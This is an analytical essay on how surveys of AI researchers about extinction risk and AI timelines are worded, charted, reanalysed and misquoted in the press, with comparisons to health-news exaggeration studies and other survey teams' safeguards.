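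Nobody has tested how the wording of a press release affects coverage of AI surveys. The closest evidence is from health news, where a group at Cardiff University has studied the question for years.

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They counted three kinds of exaggeration.

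| Exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, when the release did | News stories that had it, when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

A good deal of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was already in the press release, but some stories exaggerated after an accurate release, much as DailyAI did. The exaggerated releases got little or no extra coverage.

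The study was observational, so an exciting result might have tempted the press officer and the reporter to exaggerate independently. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, by the same group, examined 534 releases from major journals such as the *Lancet* and *Nature*, along with 582 news articles. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the university study with releases from 2014 and 2015. These studies were also observational, and testing whether exaggeration in releases leads to exaggeration in the news requires an experiment that changes the releases.

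*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested changes to the wording of press releases. Nine press offices sent the researchers 312 releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to one of four groups. For 64 releases they suggested matching the headline and main claim to the strength of the evidence, for 79 they suggested adding an explicit caveat about cause and effect, for 80 they suggested both, and the other 89 served as controls. Press officers could reject the suggestions, and the controls were often already cautious, so the groups differed less than planned.

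When releases were grouped by assignment, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence if the team had tried to align the release with it, compared with 52% if they had not. When releases were grouped by what they actually contained, the figures were 60% and 32%. This second comparison is less trustworthy because press officers chose which suggestions to accept, and may have accepted them for studies that were easier to report well. Grouped by assignment, 15% of news stories included caveats when the team had tried to add them to the release, compared with 10% otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance.

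Aligned press releases made the news 55% of the time, and so did the others. Releases with caveats made the news 53% of the time, compared with 56% for those without, a difference well within chance. Careful wording may help only modestly, but it seems to reduce coverage very little, if at all.

Publicity about the problem might also change what press offices write. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of releases overstating a correlation fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first Cardiff paper. The uncertainty ranges overlap (16–45% and 6–25%), and the fall in overstatement in news stories was not significant.

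All this concerns one mistake, claiming causation where there is only correlation. Dropping "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is a different mistake, and reporters short of space might be more likely to make it.

### A headline that can stand alone

A headline gets quoted without its article and a first sentence without its second, so each has to be true alone. Here is a replacement for the headline with the median expert in it:

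> Half of surveyed AI researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more

And a first sentence to go under it:

> An October 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Of the 1,321 who answered this question, at least half put the chance at 5% or more.

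"Median expert" became "half of surveyed AI researchers". Both phrases describe the median, but readers are less likely to mistake "half" for an average. "Surveyed" limits the claim to people who replied, and "researchers", unlike "expert", doesn't imply skill at forecasting.

Once the wording changes to "half", it must include "or more", because "Half put the chance at 5%" would be false. The qualifier is short enough even for a headline, since the Washington Examiner fitted "5% or greater" into one.

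"Permanent disempowerment" is a clumsy phrase, and some readers will not know what it means. "Or similar", which the team used on social media, is shorter, but it sounds like a milder form of extinction and doesn't suggest that people might survive. Readers can check the full wording of the question in the first sentence.

The percentage comes last in the headline so that anyone who copies as far as the number also has to copy the second outcome. With the usual order, "a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment", an editor can cut everything after "extinction" and still have a grammatical sentence.

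The first sentence says 1,321 rather than 2,778 because 1,321 people answered this variant of the question. The larger number would sound better, but a critic could check the data and find the mismatch, as happened with the 2022 round. The date is there because opinions in this field change.

The response rate goes in the second sentence: "The team invited 18,459 authors from six leading publication venues, and 15% took part." The first sentence is accurate without it because it makes no claim about people who did not answer, and no editor would print the whole sentence if the rate were added. No wording can prevent a reporter from deleting one word from the headline and writing "half of AI researchers."

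The mean can follow lower down, provided the median is next to it and nobody mentions revolvers.

### The title of the 2024 results

AI Impacts has now published the results of its 2024 round, replacing those from October 2023 as the latest. The title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, contains no percentage to misquote and properly limits its claims to the researchers who took part. The word "unsafe" is riskier because it attributes a flat verdict to a group whose members disagreed widely in every earlier round. It is also unclear whether "we" means the researchers or AI Impacts.

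AI Impacts calls the round "the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time", but the same page lists the 2023 round, which had more respondents (2,778). The line may be left over from the 2023 announcement, or it may count the people invited. Either way, a reporter who copies it will repeat the survey team's mistake.

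## Showing distributions, question variants and answer counts

In August 2022, readers had little to check claims about the survey against. The AI Impacts results page gave a median and a mean for each of the five long-run outcomes, one median for each of the two extinction-or-disempowerment variants, and a link to the raw data. The paper on the 2023 round includes much more, though some of the material was moved or removed between the January 2024 preprint and the October 2025 journal version.

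| Addition | 2022 results page | Preprint | Journal version | Misreading it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bar per respondent | None at first | Section 4.2 | Section 4.2 | "5% of researchers expect disaster" |
| Extinction-or-disempowerment variants together | Two medians under separate headings | Section 4.3, as a table | Section 4.3, as bar charts; more in Appendix E.7 | The loss-of-control figure stands for all AI risk |
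| Number of answers per question | None | Throughout; fuller file linked in Appendix E | Throughout | Everyone who took the survey answered the question |
| Diagram of paths through the survey | None | Section 6, for 2023 | Appendix A.1, for 2023 and 2022 | Nearly everyone skipped the question |
| "Within the next 100 years" variant | Not in the survey | Section 4.3 | Section 4.3 | The risk is only for the far future |
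| Comparison with non-respondents | None | Appendix D | Appendix C | Respondents are a perfect sample, or a hopeless one |

### One bar for each respondent

The chart in Section 4.2 has a vertical bar for each of 800 people, whom the team picked at random from the 2,704 who answered the "extremely bad" question. Each bar divides 100% among the five outcomes. Most bars include both the best and the worst outcome, since 64% of respondents gave some probability to each. If one researcher in twenty expected disaster and the rest were unconcerned, the worst outcome would fill a few bars and be missing from the others.

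The chart is harder to use for checking a particular number. Grace and colleagues ordered the bars by overall optimism, a weighted sum of all five answers, so neighbouring bars can have very different amounts of "extremely bad". Grace's March 2023 blog chart ordered its bars by the worst outcome, so the middle bar showed the median. Readers of the paper have to rely on the caption to learn that 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance.

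Judging the charts by eye can also mislead readers, because the total area of the worst outcome corresponds to the mean (9% in 2023), which is nearly twice the median. AI Impacts explains that area corresponds to the mean beside the 2022 charts on its wiki, but the paper's caption doesn't mention it.

### The three variants in one place

The preprint's table of the three variants of the extinction-or-disempowerment question is the most useful addition for someone checking a quotation. Grace and colleagues printed the wordings one above the other, with the words that differ in bold, so anyone who looks up the 10% median for loss of control will also see the 5% median for AI advances in general. Each row gives the number of answers, mean, median and two measures of spread for 2022 and 2023.

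Those measures of spread make it possible to test whether the gap between two variants could be chance. In 2023 the loss-of-control mean was 3.2 points above the general one. The standard deviations were 26 and 23 points, so the standard error of the difference was

√(26² ÷ 661 + 23² ÷ 1,321) = 1.2 points.

The 2023 gap is about 2.7 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but there were so few answers that the standard error was 2.7 points, so the gap was only about 1.8 standard errors. AI Impacts was therefore right to list noise as a possible explanation in 2022, but it was a poor explanation by 2023.

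The table also gives the interquartile range, the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. For the loss-of-control variant it is 29 points. The lower answer can't be below 0%, so the upper one is at least 29%, which means a quarter of the people who got this question put the chance at 29% or more. By the same reasoning, a quarter of those who got the general variant put it at 19% or more. A median of 5% or 10% doesn't show how many people gave answers that high.

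The journal version replaces this table with bar charts. The caption gives the counts and error bars show the standard errors, so readers can still judge roughly whether a gap is due to chance. But the journal version omits the exact means for the variants, and the chart labels cut off the end of each question. The general variant and the 100-year variant differ only in their last few words, so their labels look the same. The complete wordings are in Appendix E.7, beside a chart of the share of people who answered "10% or higher". That chart's caption refers readers to Section 3.2.2 for the "extremely bad" question, but that section is about full automation of labour (FAOL), and the correct section is 4.2.

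The journal text improves on the preprint in one respect, by giving each variant's share separately (47%, 51% and 41%) instead of only a range. It still describes these as the shares of people who answered "greater than" 10%, the mistake that IFLScience copied. The preprint is the better source for checking a claim about these questions.

### A time limit

Neither 2022 question variant had a deadline, so a respondent could answer 5% while thinking of the year 3000, and a critic could fairly say that the figure was irrelevant to anyone alive today. AI Impacts lists the "within the next 100 years" variant among the notable changes for 2023.

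People who saw the 100-year deadline gave nearly the same answers as people who didn't. The median was 5% in both groups, and the mean was 14.4% with the deadline and 16.2% without it. That 1.8-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so it may be chance. Either way, most of the risk that respondents had in mind falls within a century. "This century" is close to the question, but "soon" would go too far, because no version of the survey set a limit shorter than 100 years.

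### Counts and paths

The 2023 results page shows the number of answers beside most questions. For the three extinction-or-disempowerment variants it gives only a range, "655-1321 responses each", and readers have to look in the paper for each variant's count.

To tell whether people skipped a question, readers need to know how many people saw it as well as how many answered. The preprint links to a file with both numbers for every question. The journal version links only to the data and the full questionnaire.

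The path diagrams supply the rest. In the preprint's diagram, each split has the percentage of respondents who received each block of questions. A quarter of the 2,778 respondents, or about 695, got the loss-of-control variant, and 661 answered it. A reader can now take apart the 3.6% that the critics' way of counting gives for 2023:

15% took part × 25% saw this variant × 95% of them answered = 3.6%.

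Only the 15% and the 95% reflect people's willingness to answer. The journal version has a diagram for 2022 as well, showing how many answers the team analysed at each point. It came out too late for the 2023 critics to use.

The same appendix lists the answers that the team removed, so a reader can check whether it discarded inconvenient ones. For the extinction-or-disempowerment variants, it removed two impossible answers (below 0 or above 100). For the questions about dates, it removed roughly 1,350 of 17,793 answers, mostly because they were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell in later years.

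Printing every option's share also exposes mistakes. On the results page, the answers to a question about whether AI systems in 2028 will be able to explain their decisions add up to only 80%. The page lists 5% for "very unlikely", while the paper lists 26%. AI Impacts edited the page in July 2025 but left the error in. Anyone who quotes the 5% figure will make researchers look much more confident than they were that AI systems will be able to explain their decisions.

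### Who was in the sample

For the 2022 survey, readers had only the response rate, but for 2023 they can compare the team's samples of respondents and non-respondents by gender, region, PhD start year, citations and whether they work in industry. The FAQ's arguments about non-response rely heavily on this comparison, which can't show what the non-respondents think.

The journal version adds two checks in Appendix D. One is the table of answers by seniority that the team had already added to the results page. The other tests whether the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 only because the team had invited people from six venues instead of two. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues reported only that the groups had similar opinions "where we checked". The journal version gives the difference between people who had published at the two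 original conferences and people who had not, for each milestone that was also in the 2022 survey. The HLMI date differed by about three months and the FAOL date by about six years, far too little to explain shifts of 13 and 48 years.

### How Adamczewski rebuilt the dates

The published dates are harder to check than the percentages because no respondent gave them directly; they were calculated from the answers. In December 2024, AI Impacts published a reworking of that calculation by Tom Adamczewski, who develops software for fitting probability curves and was not an author of the paper. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* goes through the calculation step by step, using the same 2023 answers.

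**From three answers to a curve.** Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. (These are the median answers of the people who had to name years.) To get a probability for every other year, the analyst draws a curve through the three points. Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so can match two points exactly but usually not three. They chose the gamma curve with the smallest total of

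(p − q)²,

where p is the respondent's probability at each point and q is the curve's.

This formula treats a miss of five points as equally bad everywhere. Near the ends of the scale it isn't. Going from 50% to 55% barely changes the odds, but going from 94% to 99% raises them from about 16 to 1 to 99 to 1. Adamczewski found a respondent who had given a 90% chance within 150 years and whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. He judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. The usual remedy is to minimise the log loss,

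−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)],

which grows very quickly when a curve is nearly certain and the respondent isn't. He tried that, and then went further and replaced the gamma distribution with "flexible" curves that pass through all three points.

Critics who object to the gamma curves behind the 2047 date have found a real flaw, but it barely changes the combined forecast.

**From many curves to one.** For any given year there are now hundreds of probabilities, one from each person's curve. Grace and colleagues take their mean, and Adamczewski takes their median. An invented example with five people shows how much this matters:

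| Chance that machines can do every job by | Five people's answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 0%, 1%, 2%, 40%, 97% | 28% | 2% |
| 2150 | 10%, 70%, 96%, 99%, 100% | 75% | 96% |

For early years, most people give probabilities near zero, and a few high answers pull the mean above the median. The median later overtakes the mean, because most people are near certainty by then and a few doubters hold the mean down. In the real FAOL answers, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, and by 2200 the median is above the mean. The doubters also keep the mean curve for FAOL from reaching 80% until 2843.

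The median curve is steeper, which makes the group look surer than its members are. Adamczewski rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He chose it for convenience, since taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. Averaging the years would give misleading results. The mean answer for when FAOL will have a 10% chance is about 508,000 years, while the median is 40. Grace and colleagues record "never" as 100 million years, and two such answers among the roughly 390 people in that group would be enough to produce a mean that high.

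Adamczewski then treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of the same question and pools all the curves. Because more people answered the HLMI question, he resamples the FAOL answers so that both have equal weight.

| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

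(His table has 2110 for the middle FAOL date, where the paper has 2116.)

He favors merging because he thinks readers will remember one number whatever the authors do, and two separate dates let them pick the one they like. Of the 20 articles he looked at that cite the preprint, seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Seven articles is a small sample, but none gave only the other date.

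Adamczewski also changed what the chart shows besides the main curve. Grace and colleagues drew a few dozen individual curves and a narrow band, the 95% confidence interval for the average. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, but a casual reader could take it for the range of opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of the respondents, which for 2048 runs from a 1% to a 60% chance.

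### The suggested wording and the open code

Adamczewski proposes three descriptions of different lengths. The longest says that the median expert gives the automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and it adds the range of the middle half of experts' answers for each year. The middle one includes only the two dates and their probabilities. The shortest says that "full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". He urges writers not to report only the year with a 50% chance.

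Two dates with probabilities are a real improvement on "human-level AI by 2047", which sounds like a fixed date. The shortest version is weaker because it leaves out both probabilities and attributes the view to "AI experts" without the word "surveyed", which the middle version includes. Readers may conclude that nobody expects full automation before 2048, although the forecast gives that a 20% chance.

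The wording got an early test in January 2025, when Vasco Grilo copied it to the Effective Altruism Forum. The numbers were mostly kept intact, and even the forum's automatic summary included both dates and the range for 2048. The post's title, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, was less accurate. Grilo (2025) compared the new result with the HLMI date, which was the one people had usually heard. Compared with the FAOL date, the merged timeline is shorter at all three points in the table. Compared with the HLMI date, it is longer at 20% and 50% but seven years shorter at 80%.

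Within a week, the careful description had led to a new misreading. A commenter noticed that the middle half's range for 2103 goes up to 100%, took this to mean that at least a quarter of the experts were certain, and doubted that they were really experts. Grilo agreed that they were overconfident. But the survey didn't ask anyone for a probability for 2103. Those numbers come from extending the curves, and a person who gave a 90% chance by 2060 can end up close to 100% by 2103 without ever having claimed to be sure. Some respondents did type 100% for earlier years, so the commenter may be partly right, but the range doesn't show how many did.

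The code may be the most lasting part of the work. The earlier analysis consisted of notebooks that somebody had to run by hand in an undocumented order. The new code is public and comes with the data, and a sceptic can change its settings to switch from median to mean, or to separate HLMI from FAOL, and see how the results change. But the flexible curves come from Adamczewski's own paid service, which isn't open. The fitted curves for 2023 are stored with the code, so anyone can reproduce his results, but fitting new answers in the same way requires the service.

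AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends the report and calls its changes improvements, and Adamczewski writes that the group plans to use the code for future rounds. But the journal paper, published ten months later, still used the gamma curves, the mean and the two separate dates. The survey team's own dates from the 2023 survey are still 2047 and 2116.

### What the extra detail costs

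The paper's abstract reports a range of 38% to 51% for respondents who gave at least a 10% chance, which makes it harder to present the highest share as the only result. But the range is easy to shorten to one end, which then looks like a finding in its own right. "A majority" is the worst shortening, because the 51% comes only from the loss-of-control variant, and given its margin of error the true share could be below half. "More than a third of respondents" is accurate for all four questions.

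Every extra variant also leaves fewer answers for the others. If all 2,637 people who answered an extinction-or-disempowerment question in 2023 had seen the same one, the margin of error on a share near half would have been about 2 points. Instead, it was nearly 3 points for the general variant and about 4 for the other two. That small loss of precision was worth it to learn how much the wording matters. In 2022 the team split 311 answers between two variants, so each had a margin of about 8 points, compared with under 6 for a single question. A survey that small hardly has enough answers for a third variant.

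The merged timeline has the most serious cost, because it hides the disagreement that made merging attractive. Adamczewski's report includes the raw median answers from the four groups of respondents:

| Question | Respondents supplied | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Years | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 |
| HLMI | Probabilities | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | Years | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 |
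| FAOL | Probabilities | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

The merged forecast reaches 50% in 2073, which was 50 years away. The median answer for that date was 10% in the last group and would be 90% in the first. So 2073 is a compromise between groups with very different views, and the middle respondent in each would probably have rejected it.

Adamczewski accepts that some people might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". He replies that Grace and colleagues had already merged the people who gave years with the people who gave probabilities, and those groups also differ a lot. For retail salespeople, a 50% chance of automation by 2043 was the median view in one group but later than about 85% of the answers in the other. Anyone who objects to merging on principle should also object to the 2047 estimate.

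That reply is fair, but 2073 is not a correction of 2047, because the two numbers include different questions and combine the answers differently. Adamczewski also has little confidence in his method of combining them. A writer who has cited only 2047 needs to add the other date from the same survey and say what each date refers to, as in "an even chance by 2047 for all tasks, and by 2116 for all jobs".

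## Corrections and safeguards by other survey teams

The ESPAI's "extremely bad" question closely resembles one from an earlier poll, and a news site had misread that earlier question by 2015. Müller and Bostrom ran the poll from Oxford University in 2012 and 2013 and describe it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Respondents divided 100% among the same five outcomes, but the worst one was worded "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The machines in the earlier poll were less capable than the ESPAI's, as they only had to do most professions as well as a typical human.

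### An average becomes a headcount

Müller and Bostrom invited four groups, which gave very different answers:

| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 6% |
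| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 18% |

The 18% is an average probability, but Naked Security's *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an ‘existential threat’* (May 2015) reported it as a share of experts. An 18% average could occur if every respondent answered 18% and none expected disaster.

The article then uses the mistaken figure in a worst-case calculation. It takes 18% of the 31% who replied and concludes that even if everyone who ignored the poll were an optimist, one in twenty prominent researchers would still expect the end of humanity. This treats the 18%, which is a probability, as a share of researchers.

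The paper made the mistake easy because most of its tables give medians, but the one on outcomes gives means under a plain percent sign, with a note underneath. The abstract has safer wording, in which the experts "estimate the chance" of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. Müller and Bostrom also asked readers to take the results with "some grains of salt", a phrase Naked Security quoted, but this general warning about forecasts did not prevent the error about what the percentage counted.

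Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already reported the poll correctly in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). He wrote that the "average probability assigned" to existential catastrophe was 8%, which can't be mistaken for a share of respondents. He used the figure from the most cited authors, though his institute worked on AI risk and the 18% figure would have supported its case better. But he didn't mention that only 29 of those authors had replied.

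Whether a writer quotes 8% or 18% matters more than how they word the claim. Two thirds of the replies came from people at conferences Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. In the other two groups, which consisted mostly of technical researchers, the mean works out at about 7%. The paper points out this difference, so a writer who quotes only the 18% has less excuse for omitting it.

Müller and Bostrom tried to limit response bias and check for it. Their letter asked people to answer "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". They also picked 28 non-respondents at random, pressed them by email, and got three more replies. Those three didn't expect human-level AI clearly later than the others did, but three people are too few to settle much, and the comparison covered only dates, not the question about catastrophe. Printing the refusal of Hubert Dreyfus, a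 philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, was probably more useful. He called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom also put the raw data and the respondents' comments online. They are not known to have replied publicly to Naked Security.

### A question about dates becomes an answer about danger

In September 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, criticized the poll in an MIT Technology Review article titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He complained that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions. The paper gives both, so his complaint was fair only about the book.

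Etzioni had run his own survey. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent one question to 193 of its fellows, asking when "we will achieve Superintelligence", in Bostrom's sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty replied:

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
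| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

He added the last two rows together and wrote that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". That figure includes anyone who expected it in 26 years, as well as a fellow quoted in the article who expected it to take centuries, "But not never". The article survives in Woord's *The Era of AI*, a text-to-speech copy.

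Within six weeks, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine, MIT Technology Review, with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about the timing of superintelligence and had inferred from the answers whether respondents saw it as a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They added that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

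They also argued that the two surveys agreed. In the Müller–Bostrom poll, the median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, 27 or 28 years after people answered. Superintelligence would come later still, so one would expect most people in the other survey to pick "more than 25 years".

This is the clearest correction of a survey claim before the ESPAI disputes. It names the article, quotes the claim, identifies the missing question and appeared where the original readers could see it. But neither man had run the poll he was defending, and their own description of it is imprecise. They wrote that Bostrom "surveyed the top 100 most cited AI researchers" and that more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. If they meant respondents from that group, "more than half" could be 15 people. An outcome that is "on balance bad" is also much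 less severe than a threat to humanity's existence.

Etzioni answered on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. He did not withdraw his reading of the survey. By November 2019 the article's headline had changed to "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", the title cited in AI Impacts' summary page *Etzioni 2016 survey*. The new headline is milder, but it still reports an opinion on a subject the survey didn't cover.

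AI Impacts also made a small error on that page. According to its first sentence, Etzioni surveyed 193 fellows and 67% "of them" expected superintelligence in more than 25 years. Only 80 fellows replied, and the 54 who gave that answer were 67% of those 80 but 28% of the 193. The details further down the page give the correct count.

### "Plausible" becomes "will"

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, it asked them to agree or disagree with about thirty statements. One statement was that "it is plausible that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could, within this century, cause a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed.

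The sentence contains two hedges, "plausible" and "could". Stanford University's annual AI Index report included the figure in April 2023, and news outlets took it from the report.

| Outlet | What it reported | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune | A third of researchers think AI "could lead to" such a catastrophe | "Plausible" is gone, though "could" remains |
| Fox News | 36% of the NLP "research community" | Respondents became the whole field |
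| Futurism | A survey "conducted by" Stanford | Stanford only republished it |
| IT-Online | More than a third of "credible AI experts" believe AI "will cause" it | A possibility became a prediction |

The Fortune headline is from Bove (2023), *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, and the Fox News article is by Koberg (2023). Futurism did tell its readers that the 36% came with an important caveat. IT-Online made the worst error and was also furthest removed from the survey, since it credited the data to Atlas VPN, a company that had taken them from Stanford.

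Michael and colleagues gave each survey statement a short bold label for their charts. Respondents never saw the label "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", but its wording spread, as did the ESPAI paper's heading about "human extinction". The title of a forum summary, which begins *Survey of NLP Researchers*, went further and called a "major catastrophe plausible", although 64% of respondents who took a side had disagreed with the statement.

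The team had 327 respondents in its target group, about 5% of the 6,323 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues. The percentages leave out anyone who called a question ill-posed, felt insufficiently informed or preferred not to say. Those responses made up less than a fifth of the answers to any question, so the 36% who agreed were between 94 and 118 people. The scale had no neutral option, and the instructions told people with even a slight leaning to pick a side, so some of the 36% barely agreed.

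Michael and colleagues report in the paper that some respondents found the comparison with nuclear war far too extreme and said they would have agreed with something weaker. The team therefore thinks 36% understates how many are seriously concerned about harm from AI. In the long limitations section of the conference version, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023), the team accepts that "plausible" can mean either possible or likely, and that the difference is "great" when the subject is a global catastrophe. Respondents also had different events in mind. Some thought the idea ridiculous because nobody would hand an AI the "big red button", while others pictured a faulty warning system during a tense stand-off.

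One result suggests that many respondents took "plausible" to mean only "possible". In the same survey, 23% of respondents thought both that a catastrophe was plausible and that NLP's future effect on the world would be good. The team notes that expecting enormous benefits could also explain this combination.

A second version of the question, with "likely" in place of "plausible", would have answered this directly. The team considered giving random halves of the sample different wordings but decided against it because that would have complicated the analysis. With 327 people, each half would also have been small. But the team could have used two versions for this question alone, since it was the one most likely to reach the newspapers.

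The team had respondents guess what share of their colleagues would agree with each statement. For the catastrophe statement the average guess was 37%, almost exactly right. That figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that everybody in the field knows such worries are marginal. Michael and colleagues argue that vague wording affects the guesses and the answers equally, so comparing them is safer than relying on either alone. The guesses were rough, since respondents chose from bands 20 percentage points wide.

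No member of the team is known to have asked an outlet for a correction. Lead author Julian Michael discussed the survey in an interview on the Data Skeptic podcast, in an episode titled *The NLP Community Metasurvey*. The episode's description promises "shocking results" and doesn't mention the catastrophe question.

### A very large sample and a very low response rate

O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) received 4,260 responses to their University College London survey, which they claim is the largest social science survey of AI researchers. Grace, whose own survey competes with this one, gives its response rate as 4% in her FAQ, which implies about 100,000 invitations.

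Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54% of the AI researchers surveyed saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks. The most common worry was misinformation, at 77%. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence, and 24% disagreed.

With so many replies, the random error on the 54% is only about 1.5 points. But because of non-response, the true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 2% to 98%, by the same calculation used earlier for the ESPAI.

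Tech Brew reported the results well, telling readers that the question about general intelligence had no time limit and that the answers dated from the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived. Its headline is slightly inaccurate, because "split" describes the answers on general intelligence better than the 54% to 9% division on benefits and risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues seem to have worried more about who speaks for the field than about being misquoted. They end by writing that researchers' varied views are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", some of whom run AI companies. Their survey is good evidence that views vary, but weaker evidence of how common each view is, because people who feel drowned out have an extra reason to reply. They have no known public reply to Grace's criticism of their response rate or of how they chose whom to invite.

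### Putting the disagreement first

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys a standing panel of experts repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, so a shift in the results is less likely to come from a change in who replied. Murphy and colleagues (2025) report the spread of the forecasts as well as the median, though reporters can still quote the median alone. Some members also drop out of the panel over time, and the ones who stay may be the most interested.

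*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) investigates what drives the differences between experts' estimates, which a single median hides. It starts from the gap between the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts it near zero. But the introduction likens scepticism about AI risk to scepticism about climate science, so sceptics who read it are unlikely to trust the paper's account of their reasons, however fair the questions were.

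### The survey reported in November 2026

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The article's summary correctly limits the figure to "those questioned", but it doesn't name the survey or its authors, or give the sample size. It is therefore unclear how the authors present their sample and wording, and anyone who wants to quote the result should find the survey first.

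"Slowing or stopping" may combine the answers of people who want a slightly slower pace with those of people who want a halt, which are very different views. The question may also have included a condition, such as other countries slowing down too. Comparing the figure with the University College London survey, in which four in ten said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, would not show a rise, because a person happy with the current pace could have given that answer.

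| Team | Safeguards in the survey or report | Reply to misreadings or criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Printed the questions, the invitation and a critic's refusal; posted the raw data; pressed 28 non-respondents to answer | None known |
| Etzioni | Printed the question and the number of replies | Apologised for a quotation but kept the claim; Dafoe and Russell made the correction |
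| Michael and colleagues | Had respondents predict the result; compared the sample with the field; discussed what "plausible" could mean | None known to any outlet |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Stressed the range of views in their conclusion | None known |
| Murphy and colleagues | Used a standing panel; reported the spread of forecasts | – |

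## Measuring whether the corrections worked

The signs that a correction has worked are that the outlet amends its article, later writers quote the survey accurately, or the false claim becomes rarer. Only an amended article is easy to trace to a particular correction. Someone who quotes the survey accurately may never have seen a correction, and a claim can become rarer just because people have moved on.

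Grace wrote her FAQ with the narrower aim of keeping misconceptions from "muddying interpretation of the 2024 survey results". The fairest test of the FAQ will be how reporters handle those results, but almost all the evidence so far is about how people quote the 2023 round.

### Articles that still have their errors

No news outlet is known to have amended a story about the ESPAI. The only known amendment was made by the forum writer who added "In a survey" after readers objected. Several older articles still had their original wording in 2026. One of them, Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, attacks the Center for Humane Technology's talk and counts the answers to the extinction questions as critics did in 2023.

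| Article | Month in 2026 | Wording still in place |
|---|---|---|
| BroBible | January | Tristan Harris's "50 percent of AI researchers" |
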